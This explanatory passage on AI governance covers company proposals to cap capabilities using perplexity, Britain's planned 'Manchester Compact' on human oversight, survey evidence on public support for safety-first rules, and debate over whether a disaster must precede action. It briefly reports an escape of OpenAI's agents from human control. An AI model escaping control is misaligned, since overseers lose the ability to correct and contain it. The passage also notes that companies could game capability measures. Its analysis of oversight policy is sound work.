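On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when they could show adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Arms-control negotiators had a similar problem with underground nuclear tests, because an agreement needs a measure that all parties can use and that is hard to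 fake.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. When Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, it plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law, so British companies face no new restrictions for now.

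The proposals most clearly linked to warnings about catastrophe are therefore among those that bind nobody. Their stated reason is a fear of losing control of AI, while the reasons for the export controls, which did bind a company, are much less clear. It is still early. Several of the proposals were only days or weeks old in early December, and the ban on open-air nuclear tests came more than nine years after the accident in the Pacific that alarmed the public.

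Politicians who want to go further would probably have public support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary policies that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

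Support was weaker in China and the United States, the two countries that would need to sign a treaty first. In China, the preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance, and people preferred national to international rules. Americans had no clear preference either way. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so people might answer differently about superintelligence. But the results give little reason to expect strong public pressure for a treaty in either country.

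### Does it take a disaster?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until it causes a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Some hope for one that is bad enough to frighten politicians but small enough to recover from. One argument against waiting for such a "warning shot" is that the first serious accident might kill everybody.

Optimists also think a disaster isn't needed to prompt action. Concern about AI has been growing, especially fast in 2026. Job losses could create political pressure even if no AI ever escaped human control. Smaller incidents and public letters can draw attention to the problem, which may be enough if most people have not been paying attention. Above all, an AI catastrophe would kill politicians too, unlike most disasters. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat it as seriously as the threat of war, without waiting for voters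 to make them.

The escape of OpenAI's agents offers some support for this. Although nobody died, OpenAI paused its training, and more than a thousand AI workers signed a letter a week later. The escape seems to have had less effect on how ordinary people see AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the escape. Because the question was about daily life, it may have missed a change in how people saw the danger to humanity.

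A sceptic can reply that people's beliefs about danger are largely emotional and abstract predictions rarely move them. If so, warnings may need to be vivid, but films and detailed scenarios could provide some of that vividness without a real event. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, made people more concerned about it. They think it had this effect partly because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and nobody has comparable memories of AI.

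The optimists' best historical example is the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But the American government's first response was to build the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would do so first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details, and each built thousands of weapons.
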